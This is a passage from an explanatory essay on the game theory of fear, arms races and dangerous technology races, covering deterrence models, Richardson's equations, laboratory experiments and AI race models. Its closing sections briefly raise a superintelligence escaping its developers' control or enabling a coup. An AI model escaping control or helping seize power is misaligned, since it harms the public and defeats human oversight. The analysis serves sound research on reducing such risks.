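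Europe in July 1914 is a common example of mobilization leading to war. Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize. When Russia did mobilize, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilization wasn't directed against Germany. But historians disagree about how much Germany acted out of fear. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion, which would make Germany closer to a dominator than a frightened moderate.

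Talking could help, though this is less obvious because every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful, whether or not it is. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which messages carry information even though sending them has no direct effect on payoffs. Each state announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk" before deciding whether to arm. The example below uses the same values as the first, with m at 0.1 and d at 1.

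| Cost of arming | Message | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Dove | Arms anyway |
| 0.14 to 0.5 | Hawk | Arms unless the rival also said "hawk" |
| Above 0.5 | Dove | Arms unless the rival also said "dove" |

States in the middle group say "hawk" because they will then know exactly what their rival will do. If the rival also says "hawk", neither arms. If it says "dove", both arm. The states with the highest costs say "dove" because they would rather accept some risk for a better chance of peace. They can trust a fellow dove because the middle group, which would have been the next to arm out of fear, has identified itself. Both states stay unarmed about 38 percent of the time. Without messages, they never do. If d is 1.2 and only one state in a thousand would arm regardless, the figure is about 85 percent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100 percent as m approaches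 0, provided that d is greater than every state's cost of arming.

This result is surprisingly hopeful, but it requires both sides to interpret the messages in the same peculiar way. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores them. Some leaders who claim to be doves are also lying. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, and he later abandoned it.

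An enforceable treaty would work better. Baliga and Sjöström describe a mediator who proposes an equal division that binds both sides only if both sign. There is an equilibrium in which both sides sign, because each expects a war otherwise. But premise 3 rules out enforcement.

### Can inspection help?

Fear also spreads less easily when states know more about each other, because the trap requires each side to doubt the other. In the first arms example, suppose everyone knew just one state's cost of arming. If that cost were above 0.19, the state could safely stay unarmed despite the 10 percent chance of an aggressive rival, and a rival that wasn't aggressive would have no reason to arm. Overall, both states could stay unarmed about 73 percent of the time.

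However, knowing what weapons a rival has can also lead to war. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that doesn't know whether a powerful one is greedy or fearful. A greedy power wants the small country's resources and attacks if it thinks the country is probably unarmed. A fearful power attacks if it thinks the country probably has dangerous weapons. Suppose the greedy power attacks when it puts the chance of weapons below 40 percent, and the fearful power attacks when it puts the chance above 60 percent. If the small country keeps that estimate at 50 percent and admits no inspectors, neither type of power attacks. If inspectors reveal the truth, a greedy power has a reason to attack if the country is unarmed, and a fearful power has a reason to attack if it is armed.

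Saddam Hussein kept his weapons programme ambiguous both when he had weapons of mass destruction and when he didn't. The ambiguity did not prevent an attack, as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with the stated aim of disarming it. Ambiguity can prevent an attack only if some level of doubt deters greedy countries without alarming fearful ones. Inspection is safer when everyone knows that the powerful country is fearful, because an unarmed country can then prove that it is harmless.

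### Provocateurs and nervous politicians

Talk can also make matters worse, even when everybody knows what the speaker wants. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist from state A who knows A's cost of arming and wants A to arm. He can only make a public statement.

But suppose m is 0.1 and d is 0.6, so that without the extremist each state arms 20 percent of the time. He makes a provocative statement only when A is wavering, with a cost between about 0.22 and 0.4. If A would arm anyway, or would stay peaceful regardless, speaking would only make A's neighbour B more likely to arm. So when he speaks, B concludes that A is about to arm, and arms if its own cost is below 0.6. A expects this and arms too. Neither state can safely be the only one to ignore him, because each expects the other to react.

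The provocateur's silence is also bad for peace, because it suggests that A isn't wavering and so is more likely to have been aggressive all along. Overall, A's chance of arming rises from 20 to 40 percent, and B's from 20 to 30 percent. The paper's real-world example of a provocation is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to spark the Second Intifada. If the actions were substitutes, a provocateur could not start a conflict, but a pacifist could prevent one by persuading one side to back down.

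Domestic politics can have a similar effect. If the typical citizen wants to match whatever the rival state does, a leader who needs that citizen's support will be peaceful towards a peaceful rival and aggressive towards a threatening one, so two full democracies can get along well. The most dangerous leader in this model is one who loses office only if he stays peaceful and the rival turns out to be aggressive. He has a reason to be aggressive towards everyone, and is more likely to be aggressive than a dictator who can ignore public opinion.

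### Do spirals of fear end?

In the cases so far, each side has correctly seen what the other did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three things that can go wrong. Mistrust is one side's doubt about what the other wants or is capable of. Misperception is seeing the other's actions wrongly. Misunderstanding is doubt about what the other has seen or how much it trusts the first.

Suppose one player moves first, and the second sees the move but has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a peaceful act for an attack. Each initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is bad. If a normal first mover would keep the peace, the second player thinks he sees an attack 19 times in 100. In 10 of those cases the first player is bad, and in the other 9 the second player has misread a peaceful move. Seeing an apparent attack therefore raises his suspicion from 10 percent to about 53 percent. With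 the earlier assurance game payoffs, he attacks if his suspicion is above 50 percent, so a single mistake can start a fight between two peaceful players.

Even so, peace is easier to keep in this example when the players take turns than when they move at the same time, because the second player usually sees a peaceful move correctly and responds peacefully. With these payoffs, taking turns has this advantage as long as the chance of a misreading is below one in three.

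Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the players repeat the game and take turns moving first. If both players can see when one of them misreads a move, two normal players eventually learn that they are both normal and keep the peace for good, because each has as many chances as he needs to show it.

The outcome is different if only the player who misreads a move knows what he saw. Suppose you make a peaceful move, your neighbour takes it for an attack, and he later treats you as an enemy. You don't know about the mistake, so his hostility looks like evidence that he was bad from the start. The result can be a long conflict that eventually ends, a permanent one, or a cycle in which peace repeatedly breaks down and returns. In a permanent conflict the players stop learning about each other, since an attack no longer shows who is bad if normal players also attack out of distrust.

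These results bear on premise 5. They suggest that fear can, but need not, sustain a war indefinitely between players who would both prefer peace. An earlier one-shot model by Andrew Kydd implied that such wars would make up only a small share of all wars, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when the game is repeated, such wars can be fairly likely even if misreadings are very rare.

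However, their players care only about the present round. Someone who looked further ahead might make a peaceful move to test the other side, accepting a loss now for the chance of peace later. Kydd showed that this can work even when the initial mistrust is too high for peace in a single meeting. Past violence may make people less willing to try it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research in Uganda that found that exposure to ethnic conflict in the early 2000s reduced people's trust in others and strengthened their ethnic identity.

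### Pre-emptive attack in the laboratory

In *Preemptive Strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested whether fear alone makes people attack. Participants played in pairs for money. A player could attack by paying a small sum, which made the other player lose a larger sum and the ability to attack. In one version both players could attack, and in the other only one could. Attacking never earned money, so a player whose partner could not attack had no reason to do so except spite. Participants attacked more often when their partner could attack too.

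In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-Induced Aggression* (2017), the three researchers repeated the experiment with 176 participants, this time divided into groups that had no history with each other. They again found that fear led to attacks and spite did not. Participants were about as likely to attack a member of their own group as a member of the other.

The stakes were small, since players risked only some money. But the experiments are still relevant to the suggestion in Pomona College's notes on Hobbes, discussed earlier, that distrust can't cause conflict unless somebody has something to gain from fighting. Some participants attacked even though they had nothing to gain except safety.

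## How do arms races grow, and when do they stop?

In Baliga and Sjöström's basic model, each state decides only once whether to arm, whereas rivals in an arms race keep building up weapons in response to one another. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, repeats the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning that the sporting metaphor can mislead, because arming states, unlike athletes, have no finish line. If nothing inside the race can stop it, premise 5 is well supported. Whether anything can stop it depends largely on why the states are arming.

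### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. While serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, he began to describe the causes of war in equations. His model of an arms race has two states, A and B, with stocks of arms x and y:

Rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

Rate of change of y = lx − by + h

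A state arms faster when its rival has more arms (k and l measure this reaction) and more slowly when its own arms are already a burden (a and b measure this effect). The constants g and h stand for grievances, which make a state arm regardless of what its rival does.

The race settles down only if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose B acquires one extra unit of arms. A stops building when ax = ky + g, so the extra unit raises A's stopping point by k/a. Each unit A adds then raises B's stopping point by l/b, so after a full round of reactions B adds another kl/ab units. If this fraction is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the stocks settle, whereas above 1 each round adds more.

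Suppose both states start with no arms, and each has a burden of 2 and a grievance of 1. Their stocks stay equal, so let s be the size of each. If the reaction is 1, each stock changes at the rate s − 2s + 1, or 1 − s, so it levels off at one unit. If the reaction is 3, the rate is 3s − 2s + 1, or s + 1, which increases as the stocks grow. Each state then has about 1.7 units after one unit of time, 6.4 after two and 147 after five.

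The grievances don't appear in the stability condition. If the two states settle their quarrel, so that g and h fall to zero, the stocks in the first case shrink to zero. In the second case the stocks still grow without limit, because each state is reacting to weapons the other already has.

Smith also notes that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if every pair would be stable alone. For example, with a burden of 2, a grievance of 1 and a reaction of 1.5, two states settle at two units of arms each. If a third such state joins, each state reacts to two rivals, so its arms grow at the rate 3s − 2s + 1, as in the runaway case.

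### Nobody in the model decides anything

Richardson called his equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in the model react automatically and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could lead to war, but his equations include no condition for when war starts, and a state that spends without limit could go bankrupt instead.

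Some governments follow rules like Richardson's. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. But Richardson's model leaves out the possibility that a government will abandon such a rule when it becomes too expensive or when the rival makes a good offer.

Richardson tested the equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. Smith points out that the same growth could have come from arms industries pressing for orders at home, or from both sides reacting to a third country. He concludes that data on military spending provide only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down later, around the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

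### Arms control as cooperation

Later theorists modeled an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each state chooses whether to arm. An arms control agreement is then a form of the cooperation described earlier, and the threat of retaliation can sustain it if both sides care enough about the future.

In this account a race stops because leaders think ahead, whereas Richardson's states slow down only as their own arms become a burden. However, Fearon argues that the repeated dilemma leaves out two essential features of weapons: they accumulate, and states can use them. As with the surprise attacks discussed earlier, a state that cheats may conquer its rival before the rival can retaliate.

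### When defence looks like attack

Even a state that only wants to be safe can start an arms race if the steps it takes to protect itself make another state less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons and policies can be distinguished from offensive ones.

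| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defence looks like attack | Most dangerous. Peaceful states need forces that threaten their neighbours | The dilemma remains, but states need fewer arms to feel safe |
| Defence looks different | Peaceful states can show what they are, but may not be safe with defensive arms alone | Safest. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

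A fortress can't be moved across a border, so building one frightens a state's neighbours less than raising a mobile army of the same cost. In Richardson's terms, an advantage for defence should lower k and l, because a state can answer ten new enemy guns with fewer than ten of its own.

Premise 4 is therefore less alarming where defences work well and are easy to tell apart from offensive weapons, because a moderate's best response to fear then gives his neighbours no new reason to fear him. But many weapons are hard to classify. A shield is defensive, for example, but someone who has a good one may be more willing to use his sword.

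### Can restraint prove that a state is peaceful?

A state can also try to show that it is peaceful by not arming. The political scientist Andrew Kydd analysed this in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). According to Balsgaard's summary in *Arms Races and War* (2016), states in the model choose whether to arm and whether to attack, and each side's arming gives the other evidence about whether it is a dominator or a moderate.

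Restraint is good evidence that a state is moderate only if a dominator would lose too much by imitating it. Suppose that any state gains 6 from winning a rival's trust. A moderate that scraps half its tanks loses 4, because it is less well protected. A dominator loses 10, because it also gives up the chance to conquer anyone. Only the moderate will scrap them, so the rival learns that a state that does so is moderate. If a state scraps only a few old tanks, a moderate loses 1 and a dominator loses 3. Either type would do that to gain 6, so the rival learns nothing.

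Fearon works out a simple case in which the evidence comes only at great risk. Two states have one unit of arms each and can build another, and neither knows whether the other is a dominator. Suppose a unit costs half a year's income, next year counts 85 percent as much as this year, and an attacker with two units against one wins two times in three. Dominators always build, and a moderate builds if it thinks the chance that its rival is a dominator is above about 13 percent.

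If each side has a 10 percent chance of being a dominator, moderates hold back. Two moderates meet 81 percent of the time, stay at peace and learn that they can trust each other. But 18 percent of the time a dominator meets a moderate and attacks it. If the chance is 20 percent, everyone builds arms, and two units each are enough to deter any attack. There is no war, but both sides bear the expense of arming and learn nothing about each other. In this example, restraint reveals who is peaceful only because it leaves moderates open to attack.

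Fearon adds that the security dilemma depends on arms being costly, at least in this model. If weapons were free, a moderate would build them whatever it believed. Arming could then make matters worse only if it made the rival more hostile or more likely to strike first.

### Arming until attack no longer pays

In Fearon's main model, the states know each other's preferences. In every period, each state decides whether to build one unit of arms, sees what the other did, and then decides whether to attack. Arms never wear out. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and otherwise loses. The winner takes over the loser's territory.

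If both states are patient and value conquest enough, they build arms until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none, and then they stop.

| Superiority an attacker needs | Arms each state builds | Balance if one state adds a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 3 to 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 | 4 to 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 | 12 to 11 |

The race gets longer as the superiority an attacker needs approaches 1, and in the limit both states build up in every period and never fight. Otherwise the race ends without any authority to end it, and the states remain permanently armed and ready to fight. The model therefore supports reading Hobbes's conclusion as permanent readiness for war rather than constant fighting. Building up is wasteful, but a state that failed to keep up early in the race would lose everything.

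Arms control can therefore achieve less than it could in the repeated dilemma. The states cannot agree to stop below the stable level, because a state that cheated would win before the other could retaliate. But if arms are expensive to maintain, an agreement can help the states reduce them together. Suppose each state used to need four units and a new defensive technology makes three each enough, but a state with four would still attack one with three. Neither can safely scrap a unit first, but both gain if they do it at the same time.

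Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some nuclear arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 80 percent of a rival's missiles, and the prospect of 20 missiles in return is enough to deter it. If each state has 50 missiles, only ten would survive an attack, so neither is safe. Building up to 100 each would make both safe, because 20 would survive, and disarming back to 50 would put them in danger again. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticizes the model for its questionable assumptions about what would start or deter a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. The example depends heavily on such assumptions, since both states would already be safe with 50 missiles each if ten were enough to deter an attack.

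Fearon also finds that the prospect of a long race can cause a war before the race has really begun. In a second version of his model, arms affect the odds of winning but don't guarantee the result. Suppose each state has an income of 1 a year, a unit of arms costs 0.5, a conqueror's income rises to 1.8, the loser gets nothing, and each year counts 90 percent as much as the one before. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of arms, the states reach stability at three units each. Peace is then worth an average of 0.865 a year to each state, slightly more than the 0.860 from building one unit and fighting. If weapons are more decisive, so that the odds equal the square of the ratio, stability takes six units each. That lowers the value of peace to 0.77, so the states fight at once.

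In both versions, the two states want the same things. If instead a dominator faces a moderate, which has no wish to conquer anyone, neither can have a predictable policy. If the moderate were sure to arm, the dominator would save its money and not arm. Then the moderate would have no reason to arm either, and the dominator could arm and attack. In equilibrium each arms with some probability, which Fearon interprets as each side's uncertainty about the other leader's temperament.

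In his five numerical examples, the overall chance of war never exceeds 1.6 percent, because the moderate usually arms and the dominator usually doesn't. The moderate tends to end up with more weapons than the dominator, so counting weapons is a poor way to identify the aggressor. But the race can become more dangerous as it goes on. In one example, the chance of war rises to about 46 percent if both sides have built a unit, partly because a moderate with some arms is more willing to gamble that it has enough.

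### When more pacifists make peace harder

Balsgaard has two states repeat Baliga and Sjöström's arms game forever. In that game, fear spreads from a few aggressive states to the rest. Each state stays unarmed as long as neither has armed. Once either arms, both arm permanently, except for pacifist states, whose cost of arming is so high that they stay unarmed even against an armed rival.

The table shows the share of states that arm if they play only once and the share that arm in the first period of the repeated game. Both shares come from his formulas, with a gain of 0.1 from being the only armed state and each period counting 90 percent as much as the one before.

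| Pacifist states | Arm if they play once | Arm at the start of the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 14% | 7.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 9.0% |

More pacifists lead to fewer armed states in the single game, because every state has less to fear, but to more armed states in the repeated game. There, a dominator considering whether to arm weighs the advantage of being the only armed state against the chance that its rival will arm in response. Pacifists never arm, so the more of them there are, the more likely the dominator is to remain the only armed state.

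In this model, we can only increase the share of pacifists by reducing the harm of being unarmed. That change alone would make states less likely to arm, but more of them arm, so the effect of weaker retaliation must be larger.

Peace can become less likely even as arms races become rarer. If the share of pacifists rises from 40 to 60 percent, the chance that both states stay unarmed falls from about 90 to 86 percent, and the chance that both end up armed falls from 5.8 to 5.1 percent. The chance that one state arms and the other does nothing rises from about 4 to 8.5 percent. Whether that is worse than an arms race depends on what the armed state does with its advantage, and the states in this model can't attack each other. If they could, Fearon's objection to the repeated dilemma would apply here too, since retaliation might come too late.

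Balsgaard concludes that a state should announce that it will stay unarmed only as long as others do. He also thinks fear of starting a race helps explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, forecasters expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. The model is consistent with this, but so are other explanations he mentions, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

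### An arms race in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 students at Monash University play an arms race game for money, in fixed pairs, over 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could spend one dollar on a token, which represented a rocket. In any round, a player could also pay 1.50 dollars to "deactivate" the other. If the attacker had more tokens, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90 percent of future ones, and could no longer attack. If the two had equal numbers, this happened to both players. If the attacker had fewer, it happened only to the attacker.

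Nobody could gain money by attacking, so players who cared only about money, and knew that the others did too, would never have attacked or bought a token. The experiment had four versions.

| Version | Pairs with an attack | Average spending on tokens per player |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's tokens | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Players don't see each other's tokens | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
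| Visible tokens, one player starts half a token ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| As above, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

In the basic version, 12 pairs stayed level to the end by buying tokens in every round, and none of them fought. The other 17 pairs became unequal at some point, and 13 of them ended in an attack, usually as soon as one player was ahead. Any lead was enough to win in this version. Under that condition, Fearon's model predicts an endless race between states that want each other's territory, but many of these players raced even though they had no territory to win. In the first two versions, 82 percent of those who bought tokens said they did it for security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to deactivate someone.

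The half-token lead made equality impossible. Spending was lower than in the basic version, partly because many races ended early. A clear lead was often safer than a narrow one. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, one player was at least one and a half tokens ahead, so the other could not overtake in a single round. Most attacks came when only half a token separated the players.

Hiding the tokens prevented most attacks but didn't save money, because players still bought tokens as insurance. In the last version, players bargained over seven dollars each round and nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split. An attack ended the bargaining, so it now cost the attacker future income. Abbink and colleagues conclude that trade protects peace even without a balance of power, although players who traded also had far more to lose than those who only played the lottery.

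The experiment partly supports premise 4, since people armed and attacked out of fear when they had no material reason to. However, 55 percent of pairs in the basic version kept the peace without any authority over them.

### Do arms races lead to war?

The historical debate grew rapidly after *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates together. A high score was meant to show that both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

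In a critique with the same main title, *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) objected to both the index and the coding of cases. Multiplying the two sides' growth rates can make a build-up by one side look like a race. For example, growth of 30 percent on one side and 1 percent on the other gives a higher score than 5 percent on both. Much of the evidence also came from the two world wars, which Wallace had divided into many separate wars between pairs of states. If two allies fight three others, this method can count six wars, all with the same causes.

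Diehl tried to replicate the finding but got a much smaller difference, which could easily be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then compared different measures of arms races and different sets of disputes, and found that arming and escalation went together whichever she used. The table gives one of her results, from applying Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

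| Study | Wars after disputes with an arms race | Wars after disputes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most believable of the three, because they don't depend on an index that nobody could reproduce. They suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to lead to war when an arms race comes before it. But nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. Richardson counted 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found that historians mentioned an arms race for only ten.

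The figures don't show that the arms races caused the wars. States arm against rivals they expect to fight, so the rivalry may cause both the race and the war. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning sign, and they could be one even if they did nothing to cause war.

Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter rivals and 200 between states on fairly good terms. Disputes between bitter rivals lead to war 30 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, whether or not the states have been racing. Half of the disputes between bitter rivals follow an arms race, but only a tenth of the others do. Of the 70 disputes with an arms race, 16 lead to war, or 23 percent. Of the 230 without one, 24 lead to war, or 10 percent. These numbers look much like Sample's, although arms have no effect in the example.

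The counts could also make arms races look more dangerous than they are, because they include only states that were already in a dispute. If a build-up deters a rival from starting a dispute, as it might in Fearon's model, the build-up never appears in the table.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers needed a better theory of how arms races might lead to war, and tests that could tell a direct link from an indirect or spurious one. They also called for more studies that follow states over time. Such a study could compare the same two rivals in years with and without an arms race, which would rule out differences caused by some pairs of states always being more hostile than others. It would still have trouble telling whether an arms race led to war or the rivals armed because they already expected one soon.

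## What changes when the thing raced for is itself dangerous?

The arms races described so far are dangerous because of what rivals may do with their weapons. Some technologies could also cause a disaster while people are still developing them. During the race for the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that his team showed this was improbable but kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

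### A race with a shared disaster

Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses care or speed. If they choose the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one chooses speed, it wins. A careful winner causes no disaster, but a fast winner causes one with probability q. A disaster destroys the prize, and each team loses 20.

| Your choice, rival's choice | Your expected payoff | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.3 |
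|---|---|---|---|
| Care, care | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed, care | 10 − 30q | 7 | 1 |
| Care, speed | −20q | −2 | −6 |
| Speed, speed | 5 − 25q | 2.5 | −2.5 |

When q is 0.1, speed is better whether the rival is careful or fast, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When q is 0.3, speed yields 1 against a careful rival and care yields 5, so the race becomes an assurance game, in which each side would choose care if it trusted the other to do the same. The change comes at q = 1/6, where the payoff to speed against a careful rival, 10 − 30q, equals the payoff of 5 to care.

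Above that point, the teams need less trust as the technology gets more dangerous. If q is 0.2, a team should be careful only if its rival is at least 80 percent likely to be careful too. If q is 0.3, about 47 percent is enough.

But whenever q is below 1, a team's best reply to a fast rival is to go fast too. With a fast rival, the risk of disaster is the same whoever wins, so hurrying gives the team a chance at the prize and adds no danger. This depends on the disaster hitting everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, the risk falls only on the team that ignores safety. If that were true here, going fast would stop being the best reply to a fast rival once q passed one third.

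*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a racer does to others, and the contest itself. The two teams in the example aren't impatient, but the other two parts matter. Suppose a fast team had to pay for its rival's losses in a disaster as well as its own. Speed against a careful rival would then be worth 10 − 50q, so speed would be the better choice only if q were below one tenth. Below that level, the wish to win is enough to make a team hurry. A team ruined by the disaster would also be unable to pay for its rival's losses.

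### More teams and more enmity

Real teams can choose many degrees of caution, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this choice in a model of n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

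Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example, e would be one third, because losing to a careful rival (0) is two thirds of the way from disaster (−20) to victory (10).

Take the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than watching a rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the loss is ε/n. The two balance when

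s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its own victory would bring. If two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions.

The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 1 and μ = 4. When μ is 4, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

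| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

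The worst results occur when teams hate losing about as much as they hate disaster. A team that thinks human extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory has an enmity close to 0 and almost no reason to cut corners on safety.

### Why openness can raise or lower the danger

Whether secrecy is advisable depends on who is racing, though the table seems to support it. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that can range from 0 to 4.

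| The two capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2.9 | 0% | 90% |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0% |

A team with a capability of 3 expects to be ahead, so it takes full precautions. If it finds out that its rival is at 2.9, it has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay in front. A team with a capability of 1 expects to be behind, so it takes risks. If it knew that its rival was at 0, it could be careful and still win. Openness therefore increases the danger when rivals are close and reduces it when a team wrongly fears it is losing.

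On average, either effect can be larger. In the previous table, telling two teams each other's capability, when each knew only its own, raises the risk from 8 to 23 percent. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the same disclosure lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a model of two competing states. The better performer is more likely to win but can still lose, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves the odds. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader always wins.

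When luck plays a large part, a small lead isn't worth much, so two close rivals who know each other's capabilities have little reason to cut corners. In the main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that know nothing, even about themselves, never run more risk than states that know only their own capability. The risk also rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

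Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness helps early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and can hurt near the end. Their historical cases include two from 1957. That year the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, led the United States to speed up a space programme it had not been rushing. These cases show that states can fear falling behind with or without good information. But they are mostly about how fast states built rockets, and give little evidence on whether states accepted a higher risk of a disaster that would hit everyone.

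Openness has another use when rivals can react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing while safety research catches up at a fixed rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe, the greater the risk to both. Keeping to a slow pace is harder if the firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why. Peace could hold there only if the next round counted at least 50 percent as much as the present one. If a cheat can go unnoticed for three rounds instead of one, that figure rises to 79 percent.

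Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can only race when the risk of disaster is low enough, may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, and can only hold back when it is high. But in the two-team example, racing was possible at every level of risk. This difference disappears if each fast team in the example runs a separate risk of disaster, whether or not it wins. Joining a race then adds to the danger, and racing is a team's best response to a racing rival only when q is below one fifth. Above that, a team does better to be careful even if its rival isn't.

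### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Some American writers want the United States to build it before China does, because they expect it to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise for the sake of argument, and also assume that states are well informed and care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

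If superintelligence could defeat any army, a nuclear power losing the race might attack the leader's data centres before the system was finished. The developer could also lose control of a system that strong. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup more likely. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

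In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance, or about 11 percent, that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. They also think it would be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They say one of the main reasons arms control is rare is that inspectors usually learn other military secrets, but they expect such a project to be separate enough from ordinary AI for this not to matter much.

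That last expectation now looks doubtful, because companies say their commercial AI models are helping to build their successors. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

The strongest reply to the whole argument is that it depends on every important player seeing the danger in the same way. In the two-team example, suppose the true q is 0.3 but one team believes it is 0.1. That team will choose speed whatever its rival does, and a rival that knows this will choose speed too, even though it is right about the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. If ten rivals each independently have a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 35 percent. Katzke and Futerman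 can answer that very few states could afford such a project, but this helps only as long as the project stays expensive.

Their own example shows that a state may race even when it sees the danger. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. The United States would change its mind only if an agreement brought the 20 percent below 10, and the two sides dispute how far an agreement could lower it.

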